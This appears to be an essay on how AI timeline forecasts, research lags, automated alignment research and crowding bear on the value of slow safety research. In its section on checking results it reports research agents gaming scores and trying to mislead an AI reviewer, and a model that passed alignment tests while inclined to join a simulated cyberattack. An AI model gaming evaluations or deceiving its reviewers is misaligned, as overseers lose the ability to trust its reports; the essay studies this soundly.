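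Automated AI research is a more serious candidate. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to give an automated researcher the right aims, and that one with the wrong aims would build its own successors. If so, a method for setting an AI's aims has to be ready before the automated researcher is, even if no system can yet take over the world. But a method for checking the work of automated researchers would be most useful just after they appear.

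Other alignment research is useful only until AI is able to take over, which is the event Ord chose. Research on unemployment or on sharing the gains from AI can stay useful until AI has spread through the economy.

Forecast dates vary by years depending on which milestone counts as AI's arrival. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt uses *parity* to mean the point at which a field would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing all its people. His median forecast was early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to win wars and to maintain and improve AI, from mining to chip making. Ajeya Cotra of METR gave early 2030 for the first and mid-2032 for a close equivalent of the second that excludes warfare.

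If the hazard of each event is constant, Greenblatt's medians imply that a five-year project begun in spring 2026 has about a 49% chance of being ready before AI research reaches parity, and 67% before the wider event. Cotra's medians imply 41% and 57%. The choice of event changes the chance by 16 to 18 percentage points, about twice as much as the choice of forecaster.

A researcher who misses the first event should expect less extra time than the gap between the medians suggests. Greenblatt's median dates for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at everything are about three and a half years apart, but his median for the time between them, if parity comes before 2035, is only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, which pushes the later median date further out. He also expects the gap to be smaller if parity comes early, which is when a slow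 project is likely to miss it.

Erdil doubts that a researcher's job is much easier to automate than other remote work. If he is right, AI research will not be automated long before the rest, and the choice of milestone matters less.

### How good the forecasts have been

Long AI timelines deserve some suspicion because they have changed so much. Epoch AI once reviewed the leading forecasts of transformative or general AI. It found a median of 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which was early at the time, 2052 from a model that compares AI training with biological brains, and a date after 2100 from a model based on the history of other technologies.

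Shorter-term forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. These results are a reason to give superforecasters' dates less weight than their record in geopolitics would suggest. They provide only weak grounds for trusting company heads about 2030, because a small delay over six months may become a very long one over five years.

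Cotra's experience suggests how quickly a careful forecast can fail. In mid-January 2026, her median forecast was that, by the end of the year, AI would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. In February a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she now expected over 100 hours by December. The margin of error on the February estimate ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained few tasks that long.

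Yet she kept her probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 at 10%. Comments from other forecasters had made her think that was a bit high, but after the new result it seemed about right again. A forecaster can be very wrong about what AI can do without being very wrong about when it will transform the world, because nobody knows how capable it has to be to do that. This also limits what we can learn from Todd's scores, which cover milestones along the way. Nobody can yet score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

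The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. A few years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of remote workers was 2027, and he later moved it back. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo put the median for the automated researcher around the end of 2028, and in November the whole team moved it to 2027. His August forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would by then be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. Either the report's estimate is too high, something very unlikely happened, or his distribution was too narrow.

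The project's earlier model was also very sensitive to one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of task length get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. If those dates were medians and the hazard were constant, a seven-year project's chance of finishing before the automated coder arrives would rise from about one in ten to four in five.

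By August the AI Futures Project had added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, though he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the team admitted that its existing views might have influenced the choice of inputs.

Halstead's model gave nearly a 90% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, but he thought that was overconfident and lowered it to 80%. This raised the survival probability, the chance that no automated coder has arrived by then, from just over 10% to 20%, and almost doubled the value of any project due to finish at that date. When arrival is likely before a project matures, a slightly less confident forecast makes the project much more valuable.

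### Averaging distributions or picking one

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should adopt one side's forecast, because informed people have disagreed for too long for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. He adds that most of these people have broad distributions anyway, and suggests a mixture of the views of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil as a reasonable starting point.

As with competing theories of AI progress, someone who trusts several forecasters should average their survival probabilities for her lag, not their medians. Equal weights on Kokotajlo's March forecast, Ord's and Erdil's give these chances:

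| Lag | Mixture with Kokotajlo's March forecast | Mixture with the November forecast instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 84% | 73% |
| 7 years | 62% | 56% |
| 11 years | 48% | 45% |

(The second column uses the 50% version of the November forecast and leaves the other two unchanged, although Ord and Erdil might have changed their minds since.)

When the mixture of forecasts includes the March forecast, an eleven-year project has to be 1.7 times as good as a three-year one. Replacing the March forecast with the November one lowers this to 1.6, even though the November forecast is much more pessimistic about time. This is because in most of the cases where a three-year project finishes in time, Ord's or Erdil's forecast was closer to the truth, so there is probably time for the eleven-year project too. A funder using the mixture would approve an eleven-year project twice as good as the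 three-year alternative, but a funder using the November forecast alone would reject it, because they would require it to be 2.8 times as good.

Exactly equal weights are hard to defend. The three forecasters are predicting different events, and Erdil's is probably the latest, so the mixture may overstate the chances of slow alignment research. Forecasters also read the same reports and each other's work, so adding five more people who rely on METR's estimate would not add five independent opinions. A sensible person might give half the weight to Ord and a quarter to each of the others, or might distrust long waits after reading Todd. With half the weight on the November forecast and a quarter on each of the others, an eleven-year project still has a 37% chance. Bringing that below 20% would require putting about 90% of the weight on the November forecast.

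It can still make sense to plan around one distribution, or around a fixed date. But Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass uneventfully. That is a fair standard for the safety community as a whole, but too strict for one person's project.

### What a slowdown would add

In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked for one or two extra years. If a slowdown began at once and moved every possible arrival date back by d years, a project's chance of being ready in time would rise from S(L) to S(L − d), as it would with a pause after arrival. The proportional gain depends on the hazard in the years that the project no longer has to survive:

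S(L − d) / S(L) = exp(accumulated hazard between L − d and L).

| Forecast | Lag | No slowdown | One extra year | Two extra years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | 3 years | 90% | 93% | 97% |
| Ord | 7 years | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Ord | 11 years | 53% | 57% | 61% |
| Kokotajlo, March | 3 years | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo, March | 7 years | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| Kokotajlo, March | 11 years | 24% | 27% | 30% |
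| November forecast | 3 years | 39% | 45% | 54% |
| November forecast | 7 years | 21% | 23% | 28% |
| November forecast | 11 years | 14% | 15% | 17% |

A two-year delay raises the value of a seven-year project by 14% on Ord's forecast and by about 40% on Kokotajlo's. Eleven-year projects gain less on Kokotajlo's forecast because he thinks the hazard will be lower by then. On the November forecast, one-year projects, which are too short to be in the table, gain the most. One extra year raises their chance of finishing in time from 54% to near certainty, so even people who have given up on slow research have a strong interest in a short delay.

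The table assumes that the delay is certain and complete. Two years of AI development at half speed would push back later arrival dates by only one year, and arrival dates within those two years by less. A slowdown that begins in 2028 doesn't help if AI arrives in 2027. If the researcher gives a 30% chance to a two-year delay and otherwise expects none, her seven-year project's chance of finishing in time under Kokotajlo's forecast rises from 37% to 41%.

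She should also check whether the forecast already includes possible slowdowns. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August 2026, when it decided to forecast on the assumption that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Its survival probabilities are therefore too low for anyone who expects some restraint. Greenblatt mostly leaves out aggressive government action but includes ordinary regulation. A Metaculus forecaster who predicts when AGI will arrive ought to have allowed for both, so adding two more years to that date would count the same delay twice.

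## How long safety research takes to become usable, and whether AI shortens it

To find her arrival discount, the researcher needs her maturation lag, L, as well as the survival curve from the forecasts. A mistake about L can matter as much as a mistake about arrival. If a project she expects to take three years takes eleven, its chance of being ready in time on Ord's forecast is 53% rather than 90%. L has rarely been measured for safety research, so it makes sense to start with fields that have longer records.

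### Lags in other fields

Patents cite the research they draw on, so their dates show roughly when a paper found a practical use. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) uses these citations to track papers from four leading venues in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. On average, 10.5 years passed between a paper and a patent that cited it, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. The median gap grew from about five years in 1989 to between ten and fifteen in 2014. Some of that growth was inevitable, because a young field has no old papers to cite.

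Lags in biomedicine are similar. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, studied citations to 919,000 biomedical papers and found that for most of them, patent citations trailed citations by other papers by a median of six years. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) measures the time until a paper's first patent citation, which was 10.5 years for clinical research. The wait was shorter for basic science, and shorter for novel papers than for conventional ones, perhaps because novel papers cover less popular topics and so compete with fewer papers for inventors' attention. These lags can be measured only for papers that a patent eventually cited, so the shorter waits may be only limited encouragement for theorists.

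The most quoted figure for how long medical research takes to reach practice is 17 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags but could compare few of them, because they measured different things from different starting points. *How long does biomedical research take?* reports that three well-known estimates of 17 years covered different, overlapping parts of the process.

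Lags can also shrink in an emergency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how a COVID-19 vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Regulators authorised the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But the vaccine makers relied on many years of earlier work on related viruses and on the vaccine technology itself, so urgency shortened only the last stage of the process.

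If safety research took as long to become usable as these fields suggest, the discount would be large. On Ord's forecast, research that takes 10.5 years has a 55% chance of being ready in time, and research that takes 17 years has a 46% chance. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the chances are 25% and about 16%. But AI companies can change their software without building a factory or running a clinical trial, so safety research could well become usable sooner.

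### Two safety techniques that came into use

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human preferences. A person compares two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one, and the system learns from many such choices what the person wants. By January 2022, OpenAI was using a version of this method for its standard commercial language models, and that November it released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way. The method took about four and a half years to reach commercial use and about five and a half to reach mass use.

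Part of that delay arose because nobody in 2017 had a language model good enough to be worth training this way. If AI had advanced faster, companies would probably have adopted the method sooner. A researcher who assumes the same lag for every arrival date may therefore be too pessimistic about early dates, at least for techniques that improve existing systems.

The second case is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. In early 2020, a group of researchers proposed taking neural networks apart into small "circuits" that people could understand. In late 2023, two teams showed that a tool called a sparse autoencoder could pick out meaningful concepts inside language models. By September 2025, Anthropic was using tools of this kind in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance to check whether the model recognised when someone was testing it. As in medicine,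 the length of the lag depends on the starting date chosen. It is five and a half years from the 2020 proposal, or two years from the 2023 results.

If the lag is four and a half to five and a half years, a project would have a 77% to 82% chance of being usable in time on Ord's forecast and a 47% to 56% chance on Kokotajlo's. These figures are slightly too high, because the lag L is measured from the start of the research and both histories begin at publication.

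### The projects that never finished

Both cases are successes, so they don't show how much research came to nothing. Medicine gives some idea of how much that might be. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites an analysis of highly regarded basic-science papers that clearly promised a treatment or a way to prevent disease. Only 25% had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. When research did reach patients, the median time from the discovery to the first highly cited human study was 24 years.

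Work that would never succeed, however much time it had, should lower V. Work that is merely slow instead makes the average lag look too short, because the average includes only finished projects. The effect is strongest in a young field. Suppose safety projects take ten years on average, with the same chance of maturing in every year, and people have been starting them at a steady rate for a decade. Only 37% of the projects would have matured by now, and their average lag would be 2.8 years, less than a third of the true average.

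The two cases above can't support a precise estimate, but they show that a safety technique can go from paper to product in about five years. L is probably longer for a typical project, unless something speeds up the research.

### Handing unfinished work to AI

AI itself might do that. Vladimir Nesov makes the strongest claim for pursuing slow research even if advanced AI arrives early, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025). He expects AI systems to do much of the research on alignment at some point. Someone will then have to decide what they work on, and unless people leave that decision to the AI, they can only choose directions they understand well enough to describe. Every piece of human research changes which directions those are.

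Nesov concludes that it's reasonable to work even on research that would take people decades to make practical without AI, such as agent foundations and decision theory, which study in the abstract what it means for an agent to have goals and choose well. Interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI are more plausibly useful soon anyway. His argument doesn't depend on AI possibly arriving late, so someone certain of early arrival could accept it.

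Some arithmetic helps to show when this would work. Suppose a project needs 15 years of human research. AI able to do that research arrives in year 3, and the useful period ends in year 5. If AI makes the work go ten times as fast, the project gets 3 + 10 × 2 = 23 years of work, more than it needs. At a threefold speed-up it gets only 3 + 3 × 2 = 9, and it fails. In general, if the AI labour arrives in year a, the useful period ends in year D and the speed-up is m,

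years of work done = a + m × (D − a).

With AI labour arriving in year 3, the result depends heavily on how long the useful period lasts after that:

| Useful period ends in | Work done at threefold | Work done at tenfold | Speed-up a 15-year project needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 4 | 6 years | 13 years | 12 times |
| Year 5 | 9 years | 23 years | 6 times |
| Year 6 | 12 years | 33 years | 4 times |
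| Year 8 | 18 years | 53 years | 2.4 times |

(The researcher's ten-year theory comes close even at threefold. If the useful period ends in year 5, she misses it by four months.)

Under this formula, the first three years of human work decide the outcome only if the AI speed-up is between sixfold and 7.5-fold. If the speed-up is less than sixfold, the project fails even with that head start. At tenfold, AI could do 20 years of work in the last two years, which is enough to complete the 15-year project without the head start.

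So Nesov's case has to depend on a clear agenda helping to direct AI toward the right question. If the agenda raises the chance that AI works on that question from 20% to 40%, it doubles the expected value of the AI labour, however much AI speeds up the research.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The speed-up m is how much faster the whole project goes, not how many AI systems work on it. A thousand agents could try a thousand variations of an experiment at once, but they could not prove a theorem before somebody had stated it. When each step of the research depends on the one before, adding agents helps much less than using faster ones.

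Experiments can hold a project back too. In the example, 12 years of work remain when the AI arrives, with two years to do it. If AI does most of that work ten times as fast, at most eleven months of it can still go at the human pace for the project to finish on time. A single experiment that has to run for a year would make it late. One reader of Nesov's post made a similar point about research on ageing, which depends on watching people for decades. AI can't speed up the ageing, but it could make good use of the records if somebody starts collecting them now.

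People also have to check the results. If they need a month for each year's worth of AI research, twelve years' worth takes them a year to check. The project then misses its deadline unless they do much of the checking while the agents are still working.

AI agents that help with safety research could also bring the end of the useful period closer, because they could speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Anyone who took the end date from a forecast that ignores this, then applied a tenfold speed-up to safety work alone, would be far too optimistic.

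### Whether anyone would set AI to the task

In the comments on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to put the agents to work on the agenda. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, he expects their agents won't work on it, and the preparation will have been wasted. He concluded that researchers should work on their credibility, agree on how their research would help, and put themselves in a position to supervise agents. He also suggested leaving engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes less work.

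John Wentworth replied that company leaders hardly matter, because no company is far ahead of the others. As long as one of them sells access to a nearly leading model, anyone can use it for research. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies hold the computing power and would turn more of it to their own research once AI could do that research. Wentworth thought some companies would still profit from selling access, and he doubted that safety research needs so much computing power. Thane Ruthenis was less sure that sales would continue, since companies might withdraw their best models because of cyberattack risks, or offer them only to large, vetted customers. He added that if progress speeds up, a model three months behind the best could be far weaker.

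Events in 2026 support both sides. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents real research questions, each with a $3,000 budget for model use, plus computing time for experiments. A small organisation could afford that. But they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

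OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, gives some support to Teixeira's point about computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A company that can so readily find other uses for its chips is unlikely to have many to spare for work on an outsider's theory.

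A commenter named Charbel-Raphaël gave the harshest estimate in the discussion, that early arrival makes long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better than none, but working on it takes time away from safety work on existing systems or from policy. He also suspected that theorists favor Nesov's argument because it lets them carry on as before. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about whether the argument is right.

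His factor of ten is a guess, but moderate doubts are enough to produce it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the speed-up will be large enough, a 50% chance that someone assigns the agents to the task, and a 50% chance that people can tell whether the result is correct. If these chances are independent, the project keeps 10% of its value. If each chance is 80% instead, the project keeps about half.

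Charbel-Raphaël also worried that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. Experiments with research agents now provide evidence about that worry and about all three chances.

### Research that a test can score

The most favourable results come from problems whose answers a computer can mark. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on how a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Results are scored on a scale from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full potential.

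Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in its real training system. Anthropic tested only one idea there and used a simple scoring method, so the result may be weak evidence about the approach. This last step is still the important one for L, because a method that works only on small models is not yet usable.

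A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and inventing facts. For up to 48 hours, each team repeatedly read the literature, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. A second AI model read the code and rejected any method that used the test data or copied a stronger model.

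The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods still worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct contest.

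These times also suggest that the agents' advantage was more in cost than in speed. The agents took most of a working day to beat ideas that people had developed in a working day or less. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a person, so a funder could run many teams of agents at once and keep them running overnight.

One part of the study comes close to testing Nesov's claim. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. This seems to count against handing over agendas, but every team had also read the same published research, and Chen and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help at all. The agents relied heavily on that research. Of their proposals for stopping models from giving in to users, 98%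 built on a technique that people had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the score on that fault fell from 29% to 21%, although they compared only one run with the review and one without.

The same comparison gives some reason to worry less about flawed agendas. The agents had instructions to give the human idea a fair try, then drop it if something else was clearly better. Bad ideas did no visible harm because the scores showed which ones were bad.

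Chen and colleagues also tried the step that had failed in April. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, this closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents optimised for that audit, so the result may overstate their success, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training. Still, for faults people can already measure, the time from idea to nearly usable method may now be days.

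### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested work more like the researcher's theory. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when data has changed in ways that make a model unreliable. The agents had six days to write a paper on each question, and an author of each original paper reviewed the result.

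Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Eleven collaborators had predicted in advance whether broken environments would defeat the agents, and nine of them expected they would. The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' early ideas.

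The agents went wrong after that. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that none could work. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts were not good enough, but the agents only added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither ever started again, and each left more than half of its model budget unspent.

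A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result applies to mid-2026 and may not hold in year 3 of a plan.

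*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), dated 30 October, finds a larger role for people than the August experiment did. It studies agents that create benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score AI models, and finds that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with the ideas. The two results are largely compatible, because Chen and colleagues gave their agents the benchmarks and found that they could do without further human ideas. Somebody still had to decide what to measure, which is where *Aligning Autoresearch* finds people most important.

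Daily work inside AI companies falls between these extremes. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was only a tiny share of the agents' output.

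OpenAI's figure measures effort, so it can't be used directly as a speed-up. Even if an agent's day were worth a full human day, which OpenAI doesn't claim, total effort would be about four times that of the people alone, less than the sixfold speed-up the 15-year project needs. METR's November estimate is lower still, with AI progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as in earlier years. Both figures are for AI research in general and for 2026. They don't show how fast agents will be in a few years, but a tenfold speed-up for theoretical safety work would require a large change.

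### Telling whether the result is right

Faster AI agents don't help if people can't tell good research results from bad ones. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem could defeat the plan to automate alignment research even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

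Their argument focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do great harm and watch what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply for the powerful system. An agent trained on human approval will get better at producing work that people approve of, and its remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss.

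Combining several studies also provides weaker evidence if they share the same errors. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If the same model did all three and makes the same errors each time, the chance is one in ten. People share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of one AI model to share more of them.

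Most sciences correct such errors over time, because later experiments or practical failures reveal them. With very powerful AI, the first practical failure could be a catastrophe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports an early warning. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe problem in one version of a model that was nevertheless strongly inclined to join in a simulated cyberattack. An agent that had trained the model to do well on those tests would have reported success.

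Chen and colleagues also found that agents in the scored experiments cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported. The agents often described what they were doing in their written reasoning, but future agents may not.

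Chen and colleagues expect automated safety work to slow down as it moves to harder problems. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour, but some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Research on making AI more capable often gets quicker and clearer feedback, so the same agents may speed it up more. In the earlier formula, m would then be lowest for the safety work that most needs it, and D would come sooner.

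### What to leave for AI to finish

Nesov's argument therefore holds best for work that a test can score, which is also where it is least needed. Agents can already take up such work and complete it quickly, but they may not need much direction beyond the published literature and the test itself. Agent foundations, the field he most wanted to protect, has hardly any such tests. Agents could develop a mistaken theory there for a long time, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did on a smaller scale, and people might not notice.

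That affects what the researcher should do with the first three years of her ten-year theory. Agents seem to supply initial ideas more easily than any other part of the research, at least once somebody has set the question. They have been much worse at judging when an approach has failed and what would count as an answer. One commenter on Nesov's post thought the most valuable things to prepare were a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it can work. She could begin by writing down what a successful theory would have to predict, which approaches she has abandoned and why, and which small cases would prove her wrong. If the theory needs an experiment that takes a year, she should start that early too. She can leave the engineering until later, since agents already do it well.

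## Expert estimates of relevance and crowding

The value of the researcher's theory also depends on how much other people have done by the time transformative AI arrives. Ord recognised in a later note that a research-year counts for more if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. An early arrival can therefore deserve more attention than its probability alone would justify.

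Nobody can measure this effect before the event, so the available figures are judgements. Cotton-Barratt collected some for his 2015 report and built two models that use them. With his colleagues' median estimates, work aimed at early arrival is more valuable than work aimed at late arrival in one model and less valuable in the other.

### From unknown difficulty to crowding

Cotton-Barratt's argument starts from the premise that we don't know how hard the problem is. In an earlier essay, he pointed out that giving every child a laptop would be hard, but that people could estimate the cost fairly well. For building an economical fusion reactor, or writing down a concrete description of human values, they may not even know the right order of magnitude. As a rough test, he suggests that a problem counts as this uncertain if no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than 30% likely to contain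 the true difficulty.

Suppose a problem takes a fixed but unknown amount of work, anywhere from 10 to 100,000 research-years, and that each tenfold step in this range is equally likely to contain the true figure. There are four steps, so going from 10 research-years to 100 brings a 25% chance of success. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 also brings 25%, for a thousand times as much work. In general, if the difficulty lies between x and y, the chance that z research-years are enough is

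ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

The slope of this curve is the chance that one more research-year makes the difference:

1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

In the example, an extra research-year has about a 1 in 920 chance of making the difference if the total is 100 research-years, and about a 1 in 9,200 chance if the total is 1,000. The value of an extra year therefore falls by 90% when other people do ten times as much work. A follow-up essay by Cotton-Barratt extends these logarithmic returns from a single problem to a whole research field.

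Crowding depends on how much work people will have done on a question by arrival. A question that only three people are studying in 2026 may still be crowded if arrival comes in 2060, because their work will by then be a small part of the total. Only the people working now can prepare for an arrival in 2029, while many others will have a chance to prepare for one in 2060.

The curve can mislead when people know something about the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with an unpredictable part and a routine part that takes 1,000 units of work. If AI safety is like this and an early arrival leaves time for only 500 units, an extra unit aimed at early arrival achieves nothing, however uncrowded the field is. The S-shaped curve in the Center on Long-Term Risk's model has a similar effect, since extra work does little while preparedness is very low. The case for favouring early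 arrival therefore holds only if the small amount of work it would allow has some chance of success.

### The estimates from Oxford

In his report, Cotton-Barratt divided arrival dates for AI into two periods, "soon" (within 20 years of 2015) and "later" (20 to 70 years away). He left out dates beyond 70 years because present work would probably matter less for them. He expected the two periods to call for different work. If AI is coming soon, researchers may have to make assumptions about what it will be like and solve the problem only under those assumptions. If it is coming later, they have time to take a more comprehensive approach or persuade more people to enter the field.

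For each period, let p be the probability of arrival, r the relevance factor of work done now, and T the total amount of relevant work that people will have done by arrival. With logarithmic returns, an extra research-year is worth

p × r / T

times a constant for how many powers of ten the difficulty might span. He dropped the constant because it should be similar for both periods. Even if the difficulty spanned six powers of ten in one case and three in the other, the constants would differ only by a factor of two. Dividing the value for "soon" by the value for "later" gives

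p(soon)/p(later) × r(soon)/r(later) × T(later)/T(soon).

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published his report, to estimate each ratio.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

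Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. The median respondent thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later, but on these figures an extra research-year aimed at early arrival was worth about 3.3 times as much as one aimed at later arrival.

Crowding produces most of this result. If both periods had the same total work, the answer would be 0.33, meaning late-arrival work would be three times as valuable. Nearsightedness, in Ord's sense, matters much less because even in the highest estimate, present work is only three times as well aimed at early arrival as at late arrival. One of the five thought it was half as well aimed at early arrival.

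### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that doing extra research now doesn't change how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt found this assumption particularly questionable, since a good paper can bring new people into a field, who may recruit others. His second model goes to the other extreme, assuming that the total work on each problem grows exponentially and that past work causes the growth. If someone adds 1% to the work so far, the total will stay 1% higher than it would have been for as long as the growth continues.

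With logarithmic returns, a 1% larger total raises the chance of success by the same amount whether the total is 100 research-years or 10,000. The benefit no longer depends on how much work there will be at arrival. It depends on how much there has been already, because one research-year is a larger percentage of a smaller stock. If H is the work so far, the ratio becomes

p(soon)/p(later) × H(later)/H(soon).

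The estimates of the second term were 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. The median respondent thought that late-arrival work had received three times as much effort as early-arrival work. The product is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late-arrival work is now worth about one and a half times as much as early-arrival work.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions. The second assumes that growth never levels off and comes entirely from earlier work, and both assumptions favour late-arrival work. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The geometric mean of their estimates is a factor of about 1.5 in favour of early arrival, which is too close to 1 to support a firm conclusion.

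He was more confident that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also concluded that work aimed at late arrival does most of its good by attracting more work, and that people should design it with that in mind. A theory that takes ten years to develop is therefore worth less if the researcher works on it alone than if she publishes it in pieces and teaches it to students.

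### How easily the ranking changes

The next table shows the results of setting one input at a time to its lowest or highest estimate and keeping the others at their medians. A figure above 1 favours early-arrival work.

| Input changed | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First model: probability | 2.6 | 26 |
| First model: relevance | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| First model: total work | 0.46 | 9.9 |
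| First model: all three | 0.12 | 153 |
| Second model: probability | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| Second model: past work | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Second model: both | 0.17 | 17 |

The range from 0.12 to 153 exaggerates the disagreement, since there is no reason to think one person held all the lowest estimates or all the highest. In the first model, if the probability ratio stays at its median, 19 of the 25 possible pairs of relevance and total-work estimates favour early arrival, so the advantage is moderately stable in direction but not in size. In the second model, two of the five estimates of past work are enough to reverse the ranking.

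All the estimates came from a few people at one institute, who could easily have shared the same mistakes. They discussed the probabilities before estimating them, but not the other figures. Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could turn a clear preference for early-arrival work into a clear preference for late-arrival work. He thought more effort to improve the estimates could be worthwhile, because few people had studied these inputs.

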